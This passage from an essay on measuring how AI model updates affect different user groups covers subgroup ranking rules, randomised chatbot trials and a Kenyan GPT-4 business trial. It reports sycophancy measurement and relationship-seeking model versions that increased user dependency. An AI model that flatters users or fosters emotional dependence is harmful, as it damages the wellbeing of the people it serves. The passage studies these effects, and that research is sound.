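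Meta's system has more checks. In one experiment, very active users did better with one ranking change and less active users with another, so Meta gave them different versions. The system recommends such a rule only if the 95% interval for the main metric excludes zero. But it searches hundreds of candidate rules, and Yun and colleagues describe no correction for that search. The system also treats a second metric as unharmed if its interval includes zero, which can happen when a test is too imprecise to detect harm. Still, when Meta followed one selected rule for a month, the improvement lasted.

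### Chatbot trials that look beyond the average

No published test of an update to a deployed chatbot seems to report how the update affected different groups of users. OpenAI's comparison of free and paying users of GPT-5 measured the model's sycophancy, not its effects on people. Several randomised trials of AI assistants come closer to reporting effects by group.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues compared five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

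On average, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). But they increased the share of people who came to want the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. The increase was 4.3 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 23 people exposed (one-sided p = 0.025). If that estimate is right, the relationship-seeking versions pushed at least 4.3% of people into this pattern.

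A company could use this pattern as a harm outcome but not as a score, because it emerges only during the test. A short test can also mislead. In the trial, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that assigned 981 people to nine combinations of interface and conversation topic for 28 days. Among people who were more dependent on the chatbot at the start, those who used an expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. However, the researchers measured initial dependence after a week of use, when the interface could already have affected it.

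Women also socialised less than men by the end of the trial, and older people and previous users of companion chatbots were more dependent. These analyses were exploratory, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the results show who fared worse but not whom the chatbot harmed. They might still help in building a baseline risk score.

A randomised trial in Kenya shows clearly how an average can hide harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 small-business owners either a GPT-4 assistant or business guides. The average effect on performance was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But when the researchers split the owners by their earlier results, as planned in advance, they found that the stronger half gained about 15% and the weaker half lost about 8%. The later journal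 version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%.

A baseline risk score would have found the harmed owners here, but it might fail elsewhere. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites several studies in which AI helped less skilled people the most. A company therefore needs evidence from its own product to know which users to flag.

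In the Kenyan trial, stronger and weaker owners received similar advice, but the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help, so coaching may be an alternative to taking the assistant away.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) tested a different kind of help, conceptual maps, in an experiment where people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. People less skilled at using AI gained little from it or even did worse. The maps made people's results more similar, but this could be because weaker users improved or because stronger users got worse. A company would need to measure the effect on the harmed group itself.

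### Objections to treating flagged users differently

Predicting who is vulnerable may require private information. Fang and colleagues linked worse outcomes to loneliness at the start, attachment tendencies and previous use of companion chatbots. A company would have to ask users about these or infer them from behaviour. The score is also sensitive, because users who discover they still have the old model may realise that the company considers them at risk.

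The company can limit this data to volunteers. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. If such a test finds harm, the company can change or withdraw the update for everyone without scoring anyone outside the test. However, volunteers may differ from other users. The company can also use its training data to check whether a score that omits the sensitive information is nearly as accurate. A less accurate score may miss some harm, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

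A flagged group may also consist largely of people of one sex, age or ethnicity. Leaving age out of the score does not prevent this, because other characteristics can reveal a person's age. The company can at least compute a confidence band for the share of older people in the group.

Suppose older people make up 60% of a flagged group with an average harm of 1 point. The update might have no effect on them and harm the other 40% by 2.5 points each. Keeping the old model for the whole group would then deny older people an update that doesn't harm them. A second test can check this by estimating the effect on older and younger flagged users separately. If the update does harm older people more, giving it to everyone would also be unfair to them. If the company can change the update to remove the harm, that would avoid the dilemma.

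Another objection is that flagged users get an older model without being asked. Companies already treat users differently in randomised tests. Li and colleagues recount that Amazon randomly varied its DVD prices in 2000. New releases also change people's models without asking them. But unlike a test, which ends, a deployment rule could leave someone with an older model indefinitely.

The company could explain the risk and let flagged users choose, since there is some evidence that choice matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that such support was better only for people who had chosen it, although it shifted preferences even among those who had not.

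Choice is a weaker safeguard when the harm is attachment to the model. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes evidence from a study in which people discussed personal issues with an AI for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. The model may therefore partly shape what users want after a few weeks. A company could offer the choice before people try the update and make that offer one of the options in the second test. It should then compare everyone who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone kept on the old model.
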